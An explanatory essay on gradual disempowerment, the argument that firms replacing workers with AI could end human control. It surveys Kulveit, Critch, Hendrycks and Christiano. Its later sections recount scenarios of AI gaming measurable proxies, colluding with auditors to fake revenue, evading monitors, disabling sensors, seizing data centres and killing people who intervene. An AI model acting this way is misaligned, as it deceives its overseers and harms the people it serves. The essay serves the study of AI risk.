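# Competition among firms using AI, the displacement of human professionals, and whether it could lead to existential catastrophe

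## The claim and the steps it depends on

Some researchers argue that once firms can replace people with AI systems, ordinary economic competition could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They think this could happen without any AI system seizing power. Firms hand work to AI because their rivals do, people lose the influence their work gave them when it is no longer needed, and humans have less and less say over the economy, culture and the state. This process is known as gradual disempowerment, after *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and several co-authors. Other researchers doubt nearly every part of the argument.

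In the debate about that paper on the online forum LessWrong, under the heading *Gradual disempowerment*, a commenter simplified the paper's economic argument to two companies. Company A pays one person $5,000 a month and spends another $5,000 on five AI workers. Company B spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors prefer B. B earns more, cuts its prices, takes A's customers and spends its profits on more AI workers, until A goes bankrupt. The commenter thought A would struggle even if its AI workers did what people wanted.

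The example doesn't say how much the person in Company A contributes, and the result depends on that. At $1,000 a month for an AI worker, the person costs as much as five of them, so A keeps up as long as that person adds as much as five AI workers would. A salesperson whom clients trust might well do so, as might an engineer whose signature the law requires. B wins where no person adds that much. But B winning would not by itself show that humanity would lose control. Another participant in the same debate granted that everybody might soon be out of work, but argued that if AI systems do what their owners want, some people stay in charge and can keep everyone else alive at little cost. The same participant did not think that a typical person should find this reassuring.

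### From competition to a loss of control

Getting from a bankrupt Company A to an existential catastrophe takes five steps, and each takes the one before it for granted:

1. Firms adopt AI to keep up with their competitors.
2. AI displaces professionals instead of augmenting them.
3. People lose the bargaining power that they had because others needed their work.
4. Control over the economy and the state passes to AI systems, or to the few people who own them.
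5. The loss becomes permanent, or fatal.

The pressure to adopt AI is the least disputed part of the argument. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat human traders and politicians who win elections with AI advisers. These first adopters succeed without noticing any loss, and their success pushes competitors to follow. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to think that firms staffed entirely by AI would grow even faster. Unlike a brilliant human engineer, an AI worker can be copied as many times as the company can pay for the computers, and the company can merge what several copies have learned. Patel is imagining such a firm, as he has none to observe.

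Two ideas from economics explain why managers might replace their staff with AI even if few people like the result. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. Suppose two bakeries on one street each earn $1,000 a week if both close on Sundays. If only one opens on Sunday, it earns $1,200 and the other earns $600. If both open, each earns $800, because they share the same customers and pay an extra day's wages. Each bakery earns more by opening, whatever the other does, but both end up with less than if they had stayed closed. Companies A and B are in this position only if both would be better off if both kept their staff, and the commenter's example does not establish that.

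An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decider ignores. A bar owner who plays loud music until three in the morning counts the drinks sold but not the neighbours' lost sleep. In the same way, a manager who replaces an accountant with software counts the salary saved. If every such replacement also takes a little influence away from people who work for a living, companies will ignore that loss when they decide whether to replace someone.

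A firm can adopt AI without putting anyone out of a job. Displacement means that AI takes over tasks or jobs that people were paid to do, as when a publisher stops paying its translators and sends the manuscripts to an AI system. Augmentation means that a person keeps the job and does it with AI's help, as when the translator stays, corrects the machine's drafts and finishes three books in the time one used to take. Company A augments its workers and Company B displaces them, so the commenter's story depends on which arrangement is cheaper for the same output.

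Economists can follow the outcome of that bet in the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and $60 goes to the bakers and $40 to the owner of the shop and the ovens, the labour share is 60%. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* compares two scenarios that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled in 2024. In one, useful tasks can be endlessly complex, so there is always some work that machines can't do, and people keep their share of income, at least at first. In the other, the complexity of tasks has a limit. AI eventually reaches it, every task is automated and the labour share collapses. Each result depends on an assumption about the complexity of tasks that nobody has yet been able to check.

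A reader of the blog post *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, by jesswhittles, used history to support the hopeful assumption. The reader argued that people did not read 10,000 years ago or program 500 years ago, and that new technology may again open up kinds of work that people cannot now imagine. The same reader worried that the change might happen too fast for people to move into such work. The whole chain also assumes that AI systems will keep improving without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios make this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. A long stall would leave much of the work to people and could stop the chain at displacement.

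If displacement goes far, people lose bargaining power as well as wages. Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms because others need what one can give or withhold. A nurse who threatens to resign may get a better shift, since the ward cannot open without her. As 80,000 Hours summarise the argument, economies and governments have largely served human interests because they depended on voters, on consumers and on human labour and thinking. AI that did the labour and thinking would end that dependence on workers, and might weaken the dependence on voters and consumers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, praises the paper for a less obvious point, that cultures have so far had to keep their members economically productive, and therefore alive, but would no longer have to once AI made human labour obsolete.

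Replacing people's lost income would not by itself replace the power they had through their work. Proposals such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, are meant to give people without jobs enough money to live on. jesswhittles objects that this is a different problem from giving them a say. For example, a train driver can stop the trains by going on strike, a power that a pensioner with the same income doesn't have.

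The power that workers lose has to go somewhere, which brings alignment into the argument. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what a stated person, group or institution wants. The definition has to specify whose wants are meant, because software that sets rents may do exactly what the landlord wants and nothing that the tenants want. Making a system aligned, or checking that it is, can take time or money, or reduce performance. Researchers call this the alignment tax. One example is the time a pharmacist spends reading every prescription that the pharmacy's AI system has prepared.

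If AI systems do follow their owners, the likely result is power concentration, in which a small group of people controls the economy and the state. *Extreme power concentration*, another LessWrong post, assumes that researchers have solved alignment and still arrives at states whose rulers no longer need their citizens and so need not answer to them. Alternatively, the owners might lose control too. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours set out, a board that overrules its AI sees the share price fall sharply, and officials do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. A sceptic in the LessWrong debate objected that companies today mostly work for the benefit of their shareholders, so somebody has to explain how the shareholders lose their purchasing power, and why no politician wins an election by promising to feed people first. Without such an explanation,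 the step from workers losing power to all humans losing it remains the weakest in the argument.

### Why mass unemployment is not enough

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman may have been thinking of its effect on jobs. People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal for this. jesswhittles calls the mockery reasonable but asks whether the two threats are as separate as they sound. They certainly differ in kind, since the Depression of the 1930s put millions of people out of work and the countries it struck recovered.

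Whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on whether humanity can recover from it. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Following Ord, Joe Carlsmith suggests a simple way to make this more exact in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He compares the value of the best future humanity could have reached before the event with the value of the best one it can still reach afterwards. The event is an existential catastrophe if the second value is only a small fraction of the first. By this measure, even very high unemployment would be a setback rather than an existential catastrophe, provided that people could still vote, own property, change the law or go back to work.

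Two things could make disempowerment worse, and one is deprivation. Disempowerment is relative when people stay well off but steer less and less, like an elderly couple whose children pay all the bills and make all the decisions. It is absolute when people can no longer secure basic needs such as food and heating. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of Kulveit's paper, expects relative disempowerment to come well before absolute disempowerment. In an interview recorded in August 2025, he pictured a long period in which services get better and cheaper and people enjoy their "luxury apartments" while the machine economy keeps doubling. In his account, the frightening phase begins when some basic resource, perhaps land or power, runs short and people have to compete for it.

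It is hard to say how soon that would be. One participant in the LessWrong debate put the cost of feeding everybody at about 1% of the world's income today, a fraction that would shrink as AI made the economy grow. Another replied that food is a minimal standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take roughly all of today's income. The two estimates are compatible, and on both, supporting people gets easier to afford as output rises. The danger is that those who control the output may not keep paying for that support. According to jesswhittles, Kulveit and co-authors fear an economy so geared to the activities of AI that nobody maintains the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive.

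The other addition is permanence, which could make relative disempowerment a catastrophe too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives effective human agency a value between 0, where people have no meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and 1, where their influence is strong. A low value describes a single moment, and the disempowerment can count as permanent only if people will never have a realistic way to regain what they lost. The value is conceptual shorthand with no method of measurement, and it doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. This makes it hard to apply to a world controlled by ten owners, because those ten people would still have a lot of influence.

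Some people deny that even a permanent loss of control has to be a catastrophe. Commenting on Kulveit's paper, Matthew Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that hardly anyone regards this as bad. He argues that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could likewise be good from an impartial point of view. The comparison is limited because the aristocrats gave way to other humans, but it is stronger if AI systems come to matter morally in their own right. Ord allows for this by writing that "humanity" in his definition should include new kinds of moral agents. Carlsmith accepts that disempowerment does much less harm to the future if one is optimistic about what the AI systems would do with it. 80,000 Hours also mentions futures that would look utopian under benevolent AI management, but worries about a handover that few people would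 endorse, perhaps to systems with no conscious experience. Calling disempowerment an existential catastrophe therefore depends on a judgement about how good the resulting future would be, as well as on a forecast.

### Where the four views leave the chain

Researchers who think that competition alone can end human control accept all five steps. Those who regard misaligned AI as the decisive cause accept the steps before the transfer of control but not the transfer itself, because they expect some people to remain in charge unless AI systems pursue aims that their owners do not share. A third group rejects the same step because they expect AI that obeys its owners to concentrate power in those few people, possibly for good. People who think that human work and institutions will hold mostly reject the displacement step, because they expect professionals to remain worth paying. Those who concede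 that many jobs will go reject the next step instead, because they expect votes, laws and property to protect people whose labour no longer protects them.

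## The view that competition alone can end human control

On this view, managers cutting costs, investors seeking returns and governments trying to keep up with rival governments could together end human control of the world without anybody intending it. However, several of the best-known scenarios also involve AI systems that do not do what their owners want, so competition alone may not be enough to cause the outcome in each case.

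### The ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the last customer in the chain is a mother driving her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each replacement raises its profits. An automated fund then buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. If every industry changed this way, the economy would still build mines, roads and factories, and the statistics would still show growth, but no person would benefit.

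Alexander then argued against his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every company should trace back to human customers. Its shares should also trace back to human "stockholders of last resort". He could see this link to humans breaking only by accident. One company might turn steel into mining robots while another used the robots to produce steel, and the two could trade and grow forever without any outside customer. Or a hundred layers of companies might stand between a mine and the nearest person, with each layer serving the next slightly wrongly. Alexander gives no numbers, but if each layer preserved 99% of the aims passed to it, about 37% would remain after a hundred layers. He did not claim to know whether a whole economy could drift like this.

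A reader called Graeme objected that AI could conceivably replace managers and investors, but that nobody can replace seven billion human consumers. Even if AI made nearly all of them obsolete as workers, a few million would remain as very rich consumers because they owned the first AI systems. This is a good reply to the steel loop, but a weaker reply to the concern that most customers will slowly have less to spend. It also leaves a world run for a few million owners, which is what people worried about power concentration fear.

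Alexander's own worry was that automated companies would be nearly impossible to regulate, so people would have to rely on giving them the right goals, which he considered very hard. The harm in his essay therefore comes from misaligned software, and competition only puts that software in charge. He did not expect this future, since he thought superintelligent AI would arrive suddenly in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

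Four years later, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed the economic displacement of humans among the conditions that make extinction more likely, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They regarded an economy with few human workers as bleak but survivable. They thought survival would be in doubt once automated companies also ran the mines, oil wells and forests, and could sustain and expand an economy entirely without people. Humanity would then lose its "trade leverage", because it could no longer withhold anything the companies needed. Critch and Krueger call such an economy prepotent, meaning that it transforms the whole planet and people can neither stop nor reverse this. No single person or company would have decided to build it, so nobody in particular would have been responsible for making it safe.

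### The Production Web

Critch tells a detailed story of this risk in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, competing technology companies use a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning to sell management software. The software analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives.

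The most automated firms negotiate and deliver faster, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, eventually form a network called the Production Web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

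For a while people live well, because the web sells them plenty of cheap goods. But the firms have switched to digital currencies because human-run banks were too slow, and this leaves regulators without a paper trail. The courts can't help either, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the firms' sites are well defended and people depend on the firms for basic needs. Nobody can stop the firms, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

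Critch calls this version 1a. In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs first and managers later. In version 1c, banks and governments resist more. Some banks automate themselves and keep handling the firms' money, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the firms' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end in extinction, as does a fourth, in which automated trading organisations win people over with free houses and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year.

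Critch calls the pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Critch adds that persuading the whole group not to go to the restaurant can be easier than persuading one member.

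A process like this probably contains a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat turns up the heating when a room cools. Critch thinks competition is the mechanism here. A firm that stops automating loses business to firms that carry on, and a country that regulates loses firms to countries that don't, so reforming or closing a single company achieves little. He recommends reducing competitive pressure and giving every AI system strong preferences against pushing people aside, and thinks people arguably need both. He counts the race among AI developers to cut corners on safety as a process of the same kind. But he thinks some of these processes could do good, such as a competition to supply better regulation.

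Critch wrote the same ending for all three versions, so their agreement reflects how he understands competition and is no evidence that real economies behave this way. One reviewer called the post one of the most important on AI doom scenarios, but was unconvinced by its assumption that large parts of the economy always make the most efficient change available. In reality, big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

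Another reviewer thought that most of the problem comes from AI systems that act as agents, and compared this view to comments by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The story partly supports this view. Critch writes that the firms' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", so the boards have lost control of their own companies well before the water runs out. Boards that still had control could order their companies to spare the water. They might lose business to less scrupulous rivals, but they could also campaign for a law that applied to everyone. In Version 1c, countries compete to offer the loosest rules, which prevents such a law and makes competition between governments at least as important to the argument as competition between firms.

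### Why the economy serves people now

Critch's story starts from an economy that works for people and does not explain why it does. Kulveit and colleagues begin with that question in their 2025 paper. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
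3. As the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift away from human wants together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually to keep themselves alive.

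The second and most original claim by Kulveit and colleagues applies the word alignment to whole societies as well as to AI systems. They use "implicit alignment" for the influence people have without intending it. In their example, the farmers, hauliers and baristas who supply a cup of coffee work mostly for their own benefit, and the customer can pay for it mainly because the customer also does useful work. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. These percentages overlap because one measures income and the other measures spending. If AI did the work, the share of GDP going to pay would fall, and the share from consumer spending would fall as a result unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

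The two figures show how much of the economy currently runs through people, but not that the economy serves people because they work. A dollar buys the same amount whether it comes from a pension or a wage. If households received the same money as dividends or government payments, consumer spending could stay near 70% with a labour share close to zero. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this, and much of their paper is about why such payments might not last.

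### What would push firms that far

The paper describes four pressures on firms to hand over tasks and decisions to AI. The first is competition, which affects oversight as well as labour. A company whose managers check every investment and order would act more slowly than a rival that left those choices to AI. Another is scale, since an AI system is easy to copy and can run day and night in any country, while a human expert takes years to train.

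The third pressure comes from the law. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues saw few equivalent costs for AI, a difference they call a governance gap. Suppose an accountant earns $50,000 and the employer owes another $10,000 in contributions. An AI service that does the same work for $55,000 is cheaper than the accountant only because of the contributions.

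Their fourth pressure, anticipatory disinvestment, begins before the AI can do the job. Students who expect software to read X-rays may decide against becoming radiologists. A few years later, hospitals can't find radiologists and have to buy the software, even if it is worse than those students would have been.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest weakening the last two pressures through legislation, for instance by taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a measure costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries that don't. So this argument, like Critch's, depends on whether governments can cooperate.

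The results might look like success for a long time. The paper includes a graph from a simplified model in which AI takes over all remaining tasks within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI takes over the last task. The early years match the comfortable period of relative disempowerment that Duvenaud pictured, though more and more of the economy would be building computing infrastructure for purposes that meant nothing to people. The graph also makes the argument harder to test, because Kulveit and colleagues can accept rising wages in the early years without changing their position.

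If AI systems then outbid people for scarce resources, the disempowerment would become absolute. Food and housing could be unaffordable in a rich economy, even while entertainment and machine thinking cost almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence.

### How firms' gains reach politics and culture

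In response to the objection that voters would make their governments step in, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments and voters. They point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the same means and a similar motive.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, other states might also start to ignore their citizens. Redistribution could even make this worse, because people would rely on payments from a government that needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. AI could also replace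 much of the police and army, including officers who might have refused an order.

The oil comparison supports their case for relative disempowerment better than their case for absolute disempowerment. It suggests that governments that don't need their citizens' money give them less say. But such governments also use their wealth to keep the loyalty of the groups that matter to them, and their citizens have not died out.

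The point about culture that Davidson praised applies to ideas as well as to work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could invent and pass on ideas without any human community, so an ideology that ruined its believers might outlive them. As a small early example, they cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' systems now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. It is also a weak example of ideas spreading without people, because people did much of the spreading when they shared conversations they found entertaining.

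### Selection among AI systems

Firms that replace people with AI must also choose which AI to use. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that these choices add up to a form of natural selection. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection, which do not require genes. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, since firms adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers run more copies of the systems they prefer.

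Hendrycks worries about which AI systems would spread. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will sometimes earn more. Systems that only appear useful, or that are awkward to switch off, may also spread. If one developer builds a considerate system, another can sell a less considerate one that makes more money. He thinks people may even knowingly accept such risks. In his example, leaders who are certain to lose a war unless they give their weapons more autonomy might accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

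Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In a standard form it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies that an individual leaves, Δz is the change in the trait during copying, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, and the second measures what happens to the trait while somebody makes the copies.

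An invented example shows why the second term matters. Suppose that firms use 100 AI systems, of which 50 bend the rules. In each round, every rule-bender is replaced by an average of 1.2 copies and every other system by one. Rule-benders then make up 60 of 110 systems, or about 55%, after one round and about 86% after ten. If developers catch and retrain one in six of the new rule-benders each round, 10 of the first 60 become well-behaved, and the rule-benders' share falls to about 45% after the first round, even though they sell just as well as before.

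Hendrycks says that once Lewontin's conditions are met, the only remaining question is how intense the selection will be, which in his view depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many kinds there are and how fiercely their users compete. The direction of selection is also open, because customers, courts and developers all affect which systems get copied. In one of his own examples, Internet Explorer lost users partly because it had a reputation for being unstable and insecure, so selection favoured safety. But users could notice the crashes, and they would find it much harder to notice that a system was merely good at seeming useful.

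Hendrycks argues that nearly all industrial AI development counts as natural selection, because a firm under competitive pressure picks whatever keeps it competitive. This is his reply to the objection that firms breed AI systems deliberately, as farmers breed cattle, and can breed for good behaviour. The reply seems fair for a crowded market, but less so for one with strict liability laws or a single dominant supplier.

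*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes Lewontin's conditions as a generally accepted summary of natural selection, though it notes disputes about how general they are. It adds that variation cannot be unbounded, which raises a further difficulty for applying natural selection to AI. If developers changed the design, the data and the training method all at once, little might carry over from one version to the next. Hendrycks expects enough to carry over because developers reuse what worked before.

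He also uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. Much ordinary labour-saving software would also count. Showing that selection favours AI that is selfish in this sense is far from showing that it favours AI that would endanger human life.

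### From "not needed" to "cannot survive"

People can be unnecessary to the economy and still be safe, as many pensioners are. Hendrycks points out that the survival of tigers and gorillas now depends entirely on humans. Tigers still exist even though hardly anyone needs them, but only where people choose to leave them room.

Critch and Krueger try to close this gap with what they call the human fragility argument. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures and need clean air, water and complex food, while machines already operate under the sea and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill us, so an unstoppable process that reshapes the planet without regard for people will probably end in one of them. Any particular route to extinction is unlikely, they say, but there are many routes. If there were twenty independent routes, each with a 3% chance, the chance of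 at least one occurring would be about 46%. The total would be lower if the routes shared a cause. If all twenty depended on whether one environmental regulator did its job, they would either all occur or all be avoided, and the total could be as low as 3%.

Critch and Krueger compare an AI system created without care for human survival to a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison fits poorly with an economy that grew up selling food and houses to people, because that economy would start with farms, waterworks, pollution laws and owners who need breathable air. Critch and Krueger partly allow for this, saying that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and that automated companies might agree to support people for reasons unrelated to what people produce. The fragility argument therefore makes a good case that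 survival would depend on deliberate protection, but gives much less reason to think that the protection would fail.

People who are no longer needed could also become unable to survive because prices rise. Suppose a field earns its owner $2,000 a year after other costs, and a company offers $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels for its computers. The owner will accept unless the crop starts to earn ten times as much. If food becomes expensive as a result, the owner can easily afford it, but a neighbour who owns nothing and has lost a job may go hungry. This kind of scarcity threatens people without property first, and it would threaten everyone only if property and taxation also failed.

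Some who hold this view expect that owning property will not keep humans in power. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Millidge, who takes the decline of England's landed aristocracy as a sign that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. However, the aristocrats survived their loss of influence.

Later restatements of this view differ mainly in how confidently they predict human extinction. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described automated companies that trade in a closed loop and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. A year later Critch said he personally believed there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, on top of the risk from other AI dangers. If that happened, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. Kulveit and colleagues, who quote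 the estimate, say only that extinction is plausible. jesswhittles found the economic part of their paper the most striking and restates it as an argument for treating job displacement itself as an extreme risk. The 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes a scale of human agency on which people could in principle score 0 and still be alive.

Supporters of the view can still reply that competition would gradually weaken the protection too, because a country that sets resources aside for its people will grow more slowly than one that doesn't. How much this matters depends on the share of output set aside. Suppose that an automated economy doubles every year if it reinvests everything, and that growth falls in proportion to whatever it holds back. If supporting people takes 1% of output, roughly what one participant in the LessWrong debate thought feeding everybody would take,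 then after ten years the country's economy is about 5% smaller than that of a rival that reinvests everything. The country could probably withstand that gap. But if keeping the planet habitable meant holding back a fifth of output, its economy would be only about a third of its rival's size after ten years, and its people's safety would depend on the rival being peaceful.

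## The view that misaligned AI is the decisive cause

The companies in the Production Web use up the water and oxygen that their own shareholders need to survive. In the discussion below Critch's post, Paul Christiano asked how this could happen if each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted. He argued that such a company would also automate everything, trade with the same partners and produce as efficiently as it could, and he asked where it would spend its resources against its shareholders' interests.

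Proponents of this view think that handing work and decisions over to AI would endanger humanity as a whole mainly if the AI did not serve its owners. The researcher Carl Shulman thought competition was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

### How an aligned company could harm its owners

Christiano agreed with Critch that competition makes companies produce and reinvest a great deal, but this does not determine what they do with the proceeds. He expected an AI chief executive that served its shareholders to tell the board where things were heading and, if food or oxygen ran short, to work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

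Critch replied that the board would have given up such conversations. In his account, the AI chief executive at first meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions are what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch added that alignment comes in degrees, and that even tiny errors compound over a million decisions. Alexander's hundred layers of companies had the same problem of compounding errors.

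Christiano thought that Critch had described an ordinary misaligned AI. In his view, the AI satisfies its owners at each decision while drifting away from what they really want, which is what alignment research aims to prevent. Another participant suggested that the two men might be imagining different situations. If a small team can check the AI in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned, and competition is to blame when the company's board skips the check. If the check takes a large fraction of the human effort that went into training the AI, misalignment is the deeper problem. Part of the dispute would then be about the size of the alignment tax, which nobody can yet measure for an AI chief executive.

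Christiano also argued that people who show restraint lose ground to competitors very slowly. He estimated that if an economy reinvests 99% of its income and one person reinvests only 95%, that person's share of the economy will fall by about half by the time it has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Critch accepted that supporting people costs little in the long run, but expected ruthless firms to gain an advantage early on. A faction inside one country might put efficiency ahead of human values, in steps too small to alarm anyone, until a rival country had to do the same.

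### AI that pursues what people can measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano had already described how AI might fail its owners without a sudden revolt. He contrasts persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob figure out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. AI that learns by trial and error is much better suited to persuasion, because it can try many messages and keep the ones that work, while no quick result shows whether it has helped Bob judge Alice well. Similarly, it is easier to train AI to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and to increase someone's wealth on paper than to increase their control over resources.

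People would give AI a measure that stands in for what they want. At first, improving the measure would also serve their aim. But suppose a police force can cut complaints by 10% by preventing burglaries, and by 50% by making the complaint form impossible to find. A system rewarded for fewer complaints will eventually hide the form. Christiano expects something similar in business and politics. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and investors who wanted to change the world with their money would have advisers who only made them believe they had changed it.

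At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the economy became more complex, they would have to leave this work to AI too, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Competition would make it hard to stop relying on AI. Christiano writes that some states may "really put on the brakes", but that they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He calls this gradual loss of human control "going out with a whimper". The second part of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which could end human control much more suddenly.

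Companies and governments already pursue misleading metrics, and people have so far coped with the results. Christiano acknowledges that the early stages of the failure he describes would look much like corporate lobbying, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether anything new was wrong. His argument depends on the gap between metrics and aims growing faster than people can close it.

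He told a more detailed version in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). AI runs factories, warehouses and building sites, and designs new AI. People soon can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they go by results, which look good: Amazon pays its shareholders, the products sell, and American cities stay safe in war games. Early failures include an AI financial adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city say that all is well.

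Engineers fix these faults by penalising the AI whenever someone later discovers a deception, and they add more auditors, cameras and satellites. The AI learns to avoid anything people would eventually discover. For a long time this is nearly the same as avoiding harm, and people become healthier and happier. But AI also builds the cameras and checks the auditors' work. Watchdog systems trained to look for dangers can always produce a frightening story, so people stop listening to them. Humans could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

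Every machine in this story works towards a record that looks good to people. Christiano later stressed that none of them was trying to help people but being thwarted by the others. This is the main difference from Critch's story, because better aligned machines would have prevented the disaster even in a competitive economy.

A commenter asked why an inspection system would not expose the plan to collect a large reward. Christiano answered that the plan would have to use steps that did not look clearly bad to humans even after someone had pointed out all the catches, for example because no human could follow how the computer systems interacted. He considered this one of the main ways the story was gloomier than his actual expectations. The whole transformation in the story also takes only about three years, and he thought a much slower one would be significantly less frightening because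 people would have time to solve the problems. The story shows how measured success could hide a loss of control, but he did not offer it as his best forecast.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that if people failed at alignment as badly as possible, humanity would lose close to 100% of its potential, though not all of it. Such a failure would be an existential catastrophe by Carlsmith's proposed measure.

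### Whether gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI

Davidson raised much the same question about the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presented as rough notes after a couple of days' work. He found the paper's story convincing only if the AI was misaligned or if a few people ended up in power. He expected some people to keep their influence through income from what they own, and he could not see what would remove the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies.

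By Davidson's count, these are only dozens of people. If researchers had solved alignment, those people could ask truthful AI advisers where their policies were leading, and would learn of their coming loss of power in time to prevent it. They would also deal with one another repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each party can punish the others for breaking an agreement, so cooperation can last. Even if they failed to agree, Davidson suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever the systems had won.

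Davidson also disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle difficult problems much better. He compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This argument is good when people have reliably shown that the AI is aligned. It is weaker when a company hands over decisions early because its rivals already have, since the company's financial results may look the same whether the AI serves its owners or only appears to.

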